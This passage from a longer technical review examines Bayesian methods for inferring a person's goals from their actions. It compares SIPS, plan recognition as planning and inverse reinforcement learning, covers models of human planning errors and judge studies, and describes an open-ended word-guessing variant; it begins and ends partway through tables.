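| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

The plain version of inverse reinforcement learning works well in Taxi, where it can cover all the states. It does no better than guessing in the maze, even after nearly an hour of preparation, or in Intrusion Detection, even after five hours.

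Plan recognition as planning has the highest accuracy in every row. Halfway through the sequences, it was also ahead everywhere except in the maze, where it ranked the true goal first 70 per cent of the time and SIPS did so 75 per cent of the time. But these rankings can overstate how well it performed. Halfway through Taxi, it ranked the true goal first in every sequence but gave that goal an average probability of only 0.35. Guessing evenly among the three goals would give 0.33, so most of those first places were probably ties.

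SIPS is much faster than plan recognition as planning when there are many goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that plan recognition as planning took up to 30 times as much computation per step. In the last row of the table the ratio is about 12, because SIPS does most of its planning at the start. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS took 400 seconds to start and then about 4 seconds per step, whereas plan recognition as planning took about 330 seconds at every step.

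Part of that gap may come from the choice of planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran plan recognition as planning with their own A* search, which examined only about four times as many states as SIPS over a whole sequence. Ramírez and Geffner had also tried a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds. On their version of Intrusion Detection, with 15 goals, it solved all 30 planning problems in about 4 seconds when half the actions were visible, and the true goal was always among the most likely. On their version of Block Words, with 20 words, the fast planner ranked the true goal among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time, while an optimal planner always did but took 24 minutes.

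### Certain and wrong

On the 20-goal domain, the oracle ranked the true goal first in every non-optimal sequence, while SIPS did so in only 80 per cent. The spread of SIPS's estimates suggests that it failed in the rest because it had nearly ruled out the true goal. It gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Probabilities with that average can vary this much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, so SIPS gave the true goal a probability near 1 in about four sequences out of five and near 0 in the rest.

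The average and the spread are the same at the halfway and three-quarter points, so there is no sign of recovery, and none would be expected without rejuvenation. On the optimal sequences, SIPS was always right from the halfway point on.

The oracle can't drop a goal because it enumerates them all. It was also far less confident, giving the true goal an average probability of 0.52 three quarters of the way through. With a reward of 1 and the noise setting in these tests, no action can be more than about 2.7 times as probable as another under the same goal, so evidence builds up slowly. In SIPS, a few actions that match only one plan can determine which goal is inferred, whether or not it is the true one.

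### Locked out of the goal

Most of these domains don't allow mistakes that a person can't undo, so the table gives little evidence about failed plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested failed plans on maze walks designed for this purpose. In one, the person wants the blue gem and needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze to reach it. Without collecting them, they use their only key on the first door in the way and can no longer reach any gem. SIPS drops the red gem when the person walks past the door to it. It settles on the blue gem when they turn towards the first door on the way there, and keeps that estimate after the key is gone.

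Inverse reinforcement learning fails on this walk because it scores an action by the reward that can still follow. Once every gem is out of reach, all actions are worth zero under all three goals, so they are equally probable and the person's later actions provide no evidence. The estimate then stops changing, and red remains the most probable goal.

Red was ahead because of the shrinking reward. When a gem is five steps away, a step towards it is worth 0.12 more than a step away from it. At twenty steps, the difference is only 0.03. With the noise setting for these examples, the agent is 1.9 times as likely to step towards the near gem as away from it, but only 1.1 times as likely for the far gem. A step towards both gems is therefore evidence for the nearer one.

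Plan recognition as planning needs a complete plan from the person's current position to the goal. After the lock-out, no such plan exists for any gem, so the method assigns them all equal probability, even red, which it had already ruled out. On another failed walk, the yellow gem was still reachable, so the method inferred that the person wanted yellow, although the true goal was again blue. SIPS doesn't need a complete plan, because a partial plan that ends at a locked door is as valid in its model as any other.

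Plan recognition as planning reacts slowly even when the person can still recover. In the invented corridor of the last section, the best plan for the blue gem takes 21 actions. Someone who first walks to the second door and then goes back for the key needs 33, so at the second door blue has 12 wasted actions and yellow has none. With $\beta = 1$, the odds against blue at that point are about 163,000 to 1. Each step back adds two wasted actions to yellow and none to blue, so blue becomes as likely as yellow only after six steps. The blue particle in the last section was far ahead after two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw the same delay in their maze, where the method still gave blue a low probability several steps after the person had turned back.

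SIPS needed rejuvenation for these examples, and it used 30 particles per gem instead of ten. For the locked-out walk, it also used a better heuristic than in the accuracy tests, one that follows the corridors and ignores only the doors. The speed and accuracy in the table therefore come from a different version of SIPS than the one that copes with failed plans. One reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hand-crafted cases unconvincing and asked for failures generated by a model of an error-prone agent. There are too few examples of failed plans to give a success rate.

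### Comparison with human judges

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked human judges to watch ten walks through the maze, four optimal and six with marked detours or failures. Every six steps, the judges picked the gem they thought most likely and used sliders to rate the other two. Over all ten walks, the correlation with the judges' average ratings was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle. On the walk where the person goes back for a second key, it was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the oracle, which still favored yellow after the person turned back. A Boltzmann-rational agent undoes its steps fairly often by chance, so turning back is only weak evidence of a different goal.

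The study had very few judges, eight according to the main text and five according to the supplement. Both describe it as a pilot, and members of the group later ran larger studies. To make the comparison fair to the oracle, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose a noise setting that brought its estimates closer to the human range. But they do not report a correlation for plan recognition as planning, which was the more accurate competing method.

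*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) provides part of the missing comparison. It analyses the answers of 95 people who saw puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and guessed which of two squares the player was aiming for. Some of the squares were impossible to reach. When the player moved towards an unreachable square, people's average confidence in the reachable one fell from 0.56 to 0.24. People were willing to believe that the player was pursuing an unachievable goal, a possibility that plan recognition as planning rules out.

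Zhang and colleagues then compared several models with these judgments. Plan recognition as planning fitted much worse than a model whose planner looks a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The participants had worked on puzzles themselves beforehand, and they made about 15 moves on average before giving up on impossible ones, which supports the assumption that people start to act before they have a complete plan.

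The study doesn't test SIPS itself. Zhang and colleagues used a different planner and estimated its behavior from 100 simulations per goal instead of running a particle filter. They also designed two of their three puzzle types so that the actions would be uninformative. On those puzzles, plan recognition as planning could only give both squares equal weight.

### When the model of the person is wrong

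Another reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called the accuracy tests circular. The non-optimal sequences came from the same agent model that SIPS used to interpret them, so a good score was weak evidence that SIPS would work on agents who plan differently. Other reviewers objected that an observer seldom knows how a person plans. In reply, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept SIPS's settings fixed and ran it on sequences from other sources. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal highest after three quarters of each sequence.

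| Source of the sequences | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The agent model that SIPS assumes | 73% | 87% |
| The same model with an average budget of 8 states instead of 38 | 53% | 70% |
| The same model with a better heuristic | 90% | – |
| The same model with an uninformative heuristic | – | 43% |
| Boltzmann-rational agents | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal plans | 80% | 80% |
| People | 79% | 73% |

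Small differences in this table mean little. The supplement reports several Block Words tests with matching settings, and their results range from 77 to 87 per cent.

The larger differences depend more on how well the agent plans than on whether SIPS's model of the agent is correct. In the maze, SIPS did better when agents used a better heuristic than it assumed. It did worst with agents that used an uninformative heuristic, which only counts the parts of the goal that are still missing. Setting SIPS to assume this heuristic did not help, and its accuracy was 37 per cent. These agents behave so erratically that their actions provide little evidence about the goal.

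A wrong assumption about the agents' heuristic can still make SIPS less accurate. When the agents used a good heuristic and SIPS assumed the uninformative one, it ranked the true word first only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent when it assumed the right heuristic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether an observer needs a good model of another person's heuristic to infer their goals.

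The results for people are the most direct answer to the reviewers, since nobody knows what planner a person uses. Five volunteers each solved 15 problems in either domain. SIPS did about as well on their maze plans as on those generated by its own model, but less well on their Block Words plans. The recording program saved a sequence only once the volunteer had reached the goal, so the data include no one who got locked out of the goal. After seeing these results, one reviewer asked whether the volunteers had made mistakes and turned back or had found near-optimal plans, but the published paper does not include the answer.

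Another response to the objection is to learn how people behave instead of assuming a planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each goal on example walks, including flawed ones, and then chooses the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions. In one test, agents on a small grid with six goals made needless turns before every move. After 30 per cent of a walk, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) of 0.84, while a method that learns the best actions for each goal by reinforcement learning scored 0.57. GRAIL does no planning while it observes, but it needs example walks for every goal, whereas SIPS can start in a maze that nobody has walked through before.

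The area chair judged the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues good enough to accept, provided they acknowledged that the agent model could be wrong and that the right one is hard to estimate. Reviewers had also objected that the method was limited to deterministic worlds, where an action always has the same effect. The new tests do not address this objection, because all four domains are deterministic.

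## Telling mistaken goals, plans and actions apart

In SIPS, the simulated person can go wrong only by not planning far enough ahead. Real people make other mistakes. Someone stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may mix up the letters and build "paer", or know the right order and drop a block in the wrong place. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added both kinds of error to the agent model and tested whether the new model's inferences match people's judgments about what someone is trying to do.

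### How each error arises

At every step, the extended model samples the person's current goal, updates the plan and picks an action. An error can occur at any of these stages. The last column of the table gives the settings that best matched human judgments.

| Error | What happens at each step | Best-fitting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken goal | With probability $\varepsilon_g$, the intended goal gives way to a similar one, or returns if the person is already confused | $\varepsilon_g = 0.2$ |
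| Mistaken plan | If the plan does not cover the current step and state, the person extends it by a noisy search with a random budget | $r = 2$, $q = 0.9$; $\gamma = 0.5$ in the maze and 0.02 in Block Words |
| Mistaken action | With probability $\varepsilon_a$, the person takes a random action other than the planned one | $\varepsilon_a = 0.05$ |

The observer wants to infer the intended goal, which never changes. The current goal may be a scrambled version of it, such as the same letters in a random order. Because $\varepsilon_g$ controls both how often the person becomes confused and how often they recover, when $\varepsilon_g$ is 0.2 a confusion lasts five steps on average, and the person has a 46 per cent chance of being confused after five steps. Confusion affects the person's actions less than these figures suggest, because the current goal matters only when the person plans. For the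 same reason, someone who remembers the right spelling halfway through a plan still carries out the rest of the plan for the wrong spelling.

The planning step uses the original model's budgeted search with new settings. The average budget is 18 states instead of 38. The search is also much noisier in the maze, where it is about seven times as likely to examine a state next as to examine one whose total cost is higher by one, down from 22,000 times.

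If $n$ actions are available, the probability of an action given the plan is

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon_a & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the planned action,} \\ \varepsilon_a/(n-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A slip usually leaves the person in a state that the plan doesn't cover, so they search again from there.

Slips make filtering harder. With four possible actions, a particle has a 1 in 60 chance of drawing the same slip as the person. Even if every particle with the true goal has matched the person until then, the chance that at least one draws the slip is about 15 per cent with ten such particles and 81 per cent with 100. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles per goal and averaged ten runs of the filter.

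### One bad plan or several slips

Suppose a person walks away from the gem they want. They might have slipped at every step, or they might have made one short-sighted plan and followed it. The table compares the two explanations, assuming a slip rate of 0.05 and three alternatives to the planned action. It also uses an invented figure of one in a hundred for the share of plans that lead the person this way.

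| Steps in the wrong direction | Probability if every step is a slip | Probability if one plan is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.0095 |
| 2 | 0.00028 | 0.0090 |
| 3 | 0.0000046 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 0.0000000013 | 0.0077 |

A particular slip has probability 0.05/3, so five in a row have probability $(0.05/3)^5$, or about 1.3 in a billion. The short-sighted plan requires only one unlikely event, after which the person carries out each planned step with probability 0.95. For one wrong step, a slip is more probable than the plan. For two steps, the plan is about 32 times as probable as slips, and for five it is about six million times as probable. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, they may have made a mistaken movement, but if they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they probably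 had a mistaken plan.

Whether a mistake is a slip or a short-sighted plan affects what the observer can infer about the goal. A slip is random, so it gives no evidence of what the person wants, but a short-sighted plan is still an attempt to reach something. Five steps towards a locked door, for example, are good evidence that the person wants the gem behind it. Under a model that allows only slips, those five steps make sense only if the person has another goal.

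### What people thought the person wanted

In the first experiment, participants watched 16 walks through the maze with three gems. Some walks were optimal. In others, the person took a few false steps and corrected them, went back for a forgotten key, or used up the keys and could no longer reach the gem they wanted. The video paused at selected points, and participants picked the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal. Their pay depended on how much probability they gave to the true goal. Alanqary and colleagues excluded two of the 20 participants. The average judgments of the other 18 had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's estimates.

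The maze experiment didn't include mistaken goals, because people are unlikely to confuse a red gem with a blue one. The second experiment used 16 sequences from Block Words, and each participant saw ten of them. Some contained misspellings. In others, the person put a block on top of one they would soon need, or picked up or dropped a block by accident. The correlation was 0.86, based on 27 of the 32 participants.

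The misspelled "pear" shows what modeling the goal error adds. As soon as the tower read "paer", both participants and the full model favored "pear". The Boltzmann-rational model favored words such as "reap" because they took fewer block moves to spell. Starting from "paer", "reap" takes four moves and "pear" takes six.

The example also shows a gap in the model. "Paer" read from bottom to top is "reap", so the person could have been building "reap" upside down. Swapping two neighboring letters seems a much more natural mistake than reversing a whole word. But if the model scrambles the letters uniformly at random, both words are equally likely to become "paer", so the goal error alone can't explain why the model gave "pear" a higher probability.

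Alanqary and colleagues then removed one kind of error at a time and refitted the model. In the maze, the version without short-sighted plans did much worse when the person had planned badly, and the version without slips did much worse when the person had taken false steps. In Block Words, the version without goal errors gave poor estimates on misspelled towers, but the version without slips did worst on every type of sequence.

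The full model wasn't the best in every category, however. On maze walks with slips, the Boltzmann-rational model and the version without short-sighted plans both did slightly better, probably because the full model has more ways to explain a false step, so the step affects its estimates for longer. Some simpler models also did slightly better on the plan and action mistakes in Block Words. The Boltzmann-rational model did surprisingly well on the plan mistakes, which Alanqary and colleagues suggest is because the person only had to undo one or two actions, and these could pass for slips. This fits the calculation above, in which one bad plan is hard to distinguish from a slip until the person has followed it for a few steps.

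The correlations probably overstate the full model's fit somewhat. Alanqary and colleagues chose settings to maximize the correlation with the same judgments they used to compare the models, and in Block Words they could choose from 48 combinations for the full model but only six for the Boltzmann-rational model. They checked for overfitting by comparing the models across all the settings, and the full model usually still did better. But they also designed the sequences to contain the errors that the model covers. The experiments therefore show that people allow for such errors when they see them, but not how often people make them.

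It is less clear that people consciously tell the errors apart. After each of the last two videos, participants said whether the person had made a mistake and, if so, described it. When there was a mistake, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent in Block Words. But participants identified action mistakes correctly only 20 per cent of the time. Some couldn't remember the details, so the figure may partly reflect poor memory. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognizing the mistake.

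### When errors can explain anything

Allowing for more error makes each action less informative. If there are four possible actions and the slip rate is 0.05, a step that belongs to the plan for one gem but not to the plan for another favors the first gem by 57 to 1. At a slip rate of 0.2 the ratio is 12 to 1, and at 0.75 all four actions are equally probable under every goal, so the observer learns nothing. The Boltzmann-rational model that best fitted the maze judgments is fairly close to this extreme. Its agent is only 1.28 times as likely to step towards a gem as away from it, and Alanqary and colleagues didn't try any noisier setting.

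When a model leaves out one kind of error, another kind can also account for the same behavior. Removing either the goal error or short-sighted planning from the Block Words model raised the best-fitting slip rate from 0.05 to 0.2. Slips then had to account for behavior that the full model explained by misspellings or bad plans.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without any assumptions about how people err, what they want cannot be inferred from their behavior. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which scores every action in every state, and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. Suppose a person always takes the shortest route to the blue gem. They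 may want the gem and plan well, or they may want above all to avoid it and always choose the worst action for avoiding it. Both explanations predict the same moves in every maze, so watching the person for longer doesn't help.

Preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to identify a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a good planner into a perverse one and reversing the reward takes only a few extra instructions, so the two explanations are about equally simple. It is simpler still to say that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. That explanation is shorter than a realistic account of the person's goals and biases because it contains almost nothing beyond the information that any explanation needs to reproduce the behavior. They conclude that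 an observer needs assumptions about people that can't come from watching them.

The model of Alanqary and colleagues assumes that the goal comes from a short list, that the person searches towards it, and that slips are rare. These assumptions rule out the perverse planner from the start. But the parameter values come from fitting the model to observers' judgments, so a slip rate of 0.05 is an estimate of how often observers expect people to slip. People walking through mazes may actually slip more or less often.

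The model also uses the same error rates for everyone. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers instead compare how efficiently someone moves with that person's own baseline. Observers would then give less weight to a detour by someone who usually wanders than to the same detour by someone who usually walks straight to their goal.

### Estimating how far ahead someone plans

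An observer could estimate a person's planning budget from their behavior instead of assuming a fixed one, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas do in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023). This takes little extra computation if the person's planning method improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. A search with a budget of 20 also produces the results for budgets of 1 to 19, so the observer can test all 20 budgets with about as much computation as testing the largest one.

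They argue that Boltzmann noise can't do the same job because it depends only on how good an action is. Two exits from a maze may be equally far away, but one may be much harder to find. A person with a small planning budget will miss the hidden exit, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent treats the two exits alike.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walkers with budgets between 1 and 20. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational model. This was an easy test, because the simulated walkers planned exactly as the method assumed. On games between human chess players, the method predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, only slightly more than the 43.6 per cent predicted by a model with one fixed budget for all players. The inferred budgets are plausible, though, because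 they rise with the player's rating and with the time allowed per move. Chess games can't be used to test whether knowing the budget helps an observer infer the goal, since both players want to win.

Observing several agents can help separate goals from planning limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers agents who share a reward function but differ in how heavily they discount the future. With enough such agents, one of its two algorithms can identify both the reward function and the discount factors. In practice, the algorithm only has to match the observed behavior approximately, so more solutions remain possible than the theory suggests.

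Two recent studies of people support limited planning but not a fixed distribution of budgets. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) analyzed how 65 people solved puzzles on their phones by drawing a path through every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning eight gems ahead. They compared each player's path, up to the first time the player backtracked, with the paths of eight simulated planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, the best match was most often the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve them.

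SIPS and its extension draw planning budgets from the same distribution whether the maze is easy or hard. If people look further ahead when a puzzle requires it, these models will overestimate how often people make short-sighted plans in hard mazes. But people didn't always look far enough ahead, and they solved fewer of the puzzles that needed deeper planning, so an observer still has to allow for bad plans.

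The study more directly supports the way the 2021 model treats slips. Eluchans and colleagues compared occasional, completely random moves with Boltzmann noise, and random moves fitted the players better on every puzzle. But the best-fitting rate of random moves was higher on puzzles that needed deeper planning, so a constant rate of 0.05 is too simple.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, find that planning depth also varies within a single task. They trained simulated agents that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of future steps. Another program learned from people's behavior how to mix these agents in each situation. The table shows how often each version predicted a person's next action in episodes it hadn't seen.

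| Assumption about foresight | Crossing a road (52 people) | Overtaking on a highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| A mixture of depths that stays constant within an episode | 62% | 68% |
| A mixture that changes with the situation | 65% | 72% |

These gains are substantial, unlike the chess result. But a program that imitated people without inferring any reward did even better, with 69 and 79 per cent. The inferred depth is only a stand-in for how far ahead people think. On the highway, the change in depth near another car varied considerably between training runs.

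Modeling limited foresight improved the predictions of what people did but led to similar conclusions about what they wanted, and the second result matters more for goal inference. The reward functions learned with limited and unlimited foresight correlated at about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not much lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. In these tasks, people could rarely do anything like walking away from a gem to fetch a key, where the two assumptions would lead to the most different inferences about the goal.

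### False beliefs and changing preferences

Alanqary and colleagues assume that the observer and the person have the same model of the world. If the person goes to an alcove because they wrongly remember a key there, the observer would therefore attribute the trip to a mistaken action, bad planning or a different goal.

*More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) uses a particle filter to infer both how forgetful someone is and what they currently believe. The filter keeps a separate set of particles for each possible rate of forgetting, and the particles contain guesses about what the person remembers. Zhu, Katt and Kaski tested it on simulated users who had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. Users with moderately poor memories looked at the object for longer, and more forgetful ones went back to check it. An observer without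 a model of memory could easily mistake that return trip for a change of plan.

After 100 steps, the estimated rate of forgetting was off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different rates can lead to similar behavior, and in one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter's early estimates also included 0.6 as a plausible value. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant that used these estimates. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful users what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go. The test conditions were favorable, because the filter used the correct model of how memories decayed and the users otherwise acted sensibly.

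A person can also make a bad plan because they overlooked something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who planned their route using only the objects they paid attention to. A driver who tends to ignore ice will drive straight over it, however far ahead they plan. From 125 drives per driver, Banerjee and colleagues estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The simulation penalized hitting a parked car so heavily that even drivers with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them, which left little evidence of the tendency in their behavior.

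Preferences that change with time are harder to deal with. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$ and the later benefit $30$. The person divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. At home, joining and exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so they buy the membership. Once they are at the gym, though, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so they go home without exercising.

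Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of people who discount the future in this way generally don't reveal enough about their preferences to work out what would be best for them. An observer who only has to pick a goal from a short list needs to learn much less than a full reward function. But an observer using the 2021 model would still have to treat either buying the membership or going home as a mistake, even though the person meant to do both.

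## Guessing a word from hundreds: goals not listed in advance

In the maze and the earlier versions of Block Words, the observer had a short list of possible goals. Outside such tests, observers usually have no list. Someone who sees a friend fill a kettle thinks of tea without first considering every other use for hot water.

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted SIPS to this situation and tested it on a harder version of Block Words. The goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which gives 145 to 807 possible words, depending on the puzzle. The adapted method, open-ended SIPS, considers only some of these words. It proposes a few at a time by completing what the person has just built, much as a phone completes a half-typed word, and uses planning to drop the ones that don't fit the person's actions.

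### A particle without a plan

This version of SIPS doesn't sample plans, so each particle contains only a word. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each action, based on the estimated number of actions needed to finish the word. With $\beta = 1$, as in the study, an action that adds one step to the task is 0.37 times as probable as the best action.

The estimates come from real-time heuristic search. The program starts with a planning heuristic's estimate $h(s)$ of the cost from each state. It then looks at states near the current one and corrects their estimates from those of their neighbours:

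$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_a \big[\,1 + h(s_a)\,\big],$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. In the invented corridor from the section on the SIPS algorithm, someone without a key at the second locked door is three squares from the blue gem by Manhattan distance. Every square they can step to is four squares from it, so the search raises the estimate from 3 to 5. As it repeats this for nearby squares, the dead end looks steadily worse, until going back for the other key looks better.

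The program keeps the corrected cost estimates, so they improve as the person moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let each search examine up to 100 states and ran a new search every two actions. A small search can still leave the estimates wrong, which can make the simulated person short-sighted. Because the search is deterministic, this happens in the same way for every simulated person who wants the same word.

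*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) uses an earlier form of this agent model. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses the model in an assistant that also interprets spoken requests. The possible goals there are four gems or about a dozen household tasks, so the assistant enumerates them all, which avoids sampling error. Enumerating hundreds of words is slow, so the program needs a way to propose good candidates.

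### Completing a tower

Words in this game read from top to bottom, so the person places the last letter first. Someone spelling "pink" puts n on k, then i on n, then p on i. A half-built tower is therefore the end of a word, and the program proposes words by adding letters to it.

It chooses each letter with a 5-gram model, a table of how often each letter occurs next to any given four letters. The table comes from English word frequencies, flattened so that common words dominate less. The best fit comes from taking the fourth root of each frequency, so a word 10,000 times as common as another counts as only ten times as common. Drawing a completion takes about the same time however many words the blocks can spell.

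The program also has to choose which tower to complete. It usually picks the one the person last added to, if that tower looks like part of a word. If it doesn't, the person may have moved the block to get at one underneath, so the program looks for words that use one of the uncovered blocks. If that fails too, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look most like parts of words.

### One pass of the algorithm

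After each action, open-ended SIPS goes through the following steps:

1. It proposes $N$ new words.
2. For each new word, it goes back to the start and computes how probable each of the person's actions would have been if that word were the goal.
3. It gives each new word a weight, which is its joint probability with everything observed, divided by the probability of proposing it.
4. It updates the costs for the words it already had and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
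5. It resamples the old and new words together down to $N$ particles.
6. It merges particles that contain the same word and adds up their weights.

The weight in step 3 is

$$w = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, g)}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)},$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior probability of the word and $Q$ is the proposal. Actions always have the same effect in this game, so the formula needs no term for how the state changes.

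This is a variant of rejuvenation. The program adds new particles instead of changing existing ones and accepting or rejecting each change. The particles' weights then determine which survive. A word that resampling has removed can return whenever the program proposes it again.

Merging loses no information, but leaves fewer than $N$ words. If $N$ is 2 and two words have 75 and 25 per cent of the weight, independent drawing picks the same word twice 62 per cent of the time. The GenParticleFilters.jl documentation page *Particle Filter Resizing* describes an alternative that never makes copies if the original particles are all different.

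### Pink or wink

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which a person has just put i on top of n and k. The word "pink" comes to mind, but then the person puts t on top of p. They could still complete "pink" by adding p to the tower, yet someone who wanted that word would have no reason to cover the block they needed next.

To calculate the weights in an invented example, suppose t was sitting on w, the only words to consider are "pink" and "wink", and moving a block counts as one action. "Pink" has twice the prior probability of "wink", and both words explain the earlier moves equally well. The proposal gives "pink" a probability of 0.8 and "wink" 0.2, so ten proposals typically contain eight copies of "pink" and two of "wink".

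If the goal is "pink", the person can finish in one move, but putting t on p first raises the total to three. If the goal is "wink", the person has to move t anyway, and putting it on p is as good as putting it on the table. There are eight possible moves, and the Boltzmann formula gives putting t on p a probability of 0.056 under "pink" and 0.33 under "wink".

| | Pink | Wink |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, in relative terms | 2 | 1 |
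| Copies among ten proposals | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of each copy after i goes on n | 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Share of the total weight | 67% | 33% |
| Probability of moving t onto p | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| Share of the total weight after that move | 25% | 75% |
| The same share without the division | 58% | 42% |

Before t moves, the correct probability of "pink" is two thirds, and the weighted copies give exactly that. The proposal produces four times as many copies of "pink" as of "wink", and dividing by $Q$ cancels the excess. Without the division, the program would count the proposal's bias towards "pink" on top of the prior. It would start at 89 per cent for "pink" and still rate it more likely than "wink" after the person had buried the p.

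If the proposal's probabilities hadn't changed, drawing ten more proposals after the move would leave the shares the same, because new words get weights based on the whole sequence of moves.

In the actual program the division is harder, because the same word can come from different towers. The exact value of $Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)$ is a sum over all the towers the program might have picked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the sum by dividing by the word's probability given the tower the program picked, and state that this is right on average.

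That holds only if every tower can lead to every word, but completing "ink" can never produce "map". Suppose the towers "ink" and "ap" are both on the table, "wink" and "map" explain the actions equally well, and the program chooses to complete "ink" nine times out of ten. The division corrects for the chance of proposing "wink" from "ink", but not for the nine-in-ten chance of picking "ink" in the first place. On average, "wink" would get nine times as much total weight as "map", when they should be equal. The method as described therefore seems to keep some of the bias the division is meant to remove.

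### Replaying the past

The program has to score each new word on every action observed so far, as it does for goal moves in ordinary rejuvenation, so the computation can grow with the square of the number of actions. With 50 proposals after each of twelve actions, it would need 3,900 action probabilities.

Because the search is deterministic, the program can reduce this computation by saving the action probabilities for each word and reusing them if the word is proposed again. A word first proposed at the fifth action and again at the ninth needs only four new probabilities the second time. If the 600 proposals in the example contain 60 different words, the program computes at most 60 × 12 = 720 probabilities. The original SIPS couldn't reuse results this way, because two particles with the same goal usually had different plans.

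According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this reuse makes the running time grow almost in proportion to the number of actions. They note that discarding old observations would guarantee this rate of growth.

### A hundred people at a word game

The study compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people in the United States. Each participant saw eight of the 16 scenarios, so 50 people judged each one. The animation paused every few actions, and participants typed any words they thought likely or deleted earlier guesses. If the correct word was among $n$ guesses, they earned a bonus of $0.10/n$ dollars, which discouraged long lists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assigned each word on a list of $n$ guesses a probability of $1/n$.

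The scenarios fell into four conditions. In the simplest, called "bottom-up friendly", the person built the word more or less in order, so completing the latest tower was a good strategy. In another, some of the obvious completions were irrational given the person's moves, as with "pink". In the garden-path condition, the first moves seemed to spell one word but only cleared the way for another. The last condition used long or uncommon words, such as "chump" and "wizard".

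The comparison included two other methods. One enumerated every word the blocks could spell, using the same model of the person. The other proposed words after each action, without weighting them or keeping earlier ones.

To measure similarity, the researchers compared the probabilities that people and the program gave each word. They added up the smaller probability for each word and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If people were split evenly between "pink" and "wink" and a program chose only "pink", the similarity would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The researchers preferred this to a correlation because two sets of guesses can correlate well just because both give hundreds of words a probability of zero.

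Open-ended SIPS had a similarity to people of 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for enumeration and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Random halves of the participants had a similarity of 0.44 to each other. In the table, accuracy is the average probability of the true word over all the pauses, including early ones when almost any word was possible. The paper reports accuracy from two sets of runs, which differ slightly.

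| Method | Similarity to people | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.439 | 0.139 | – | – |
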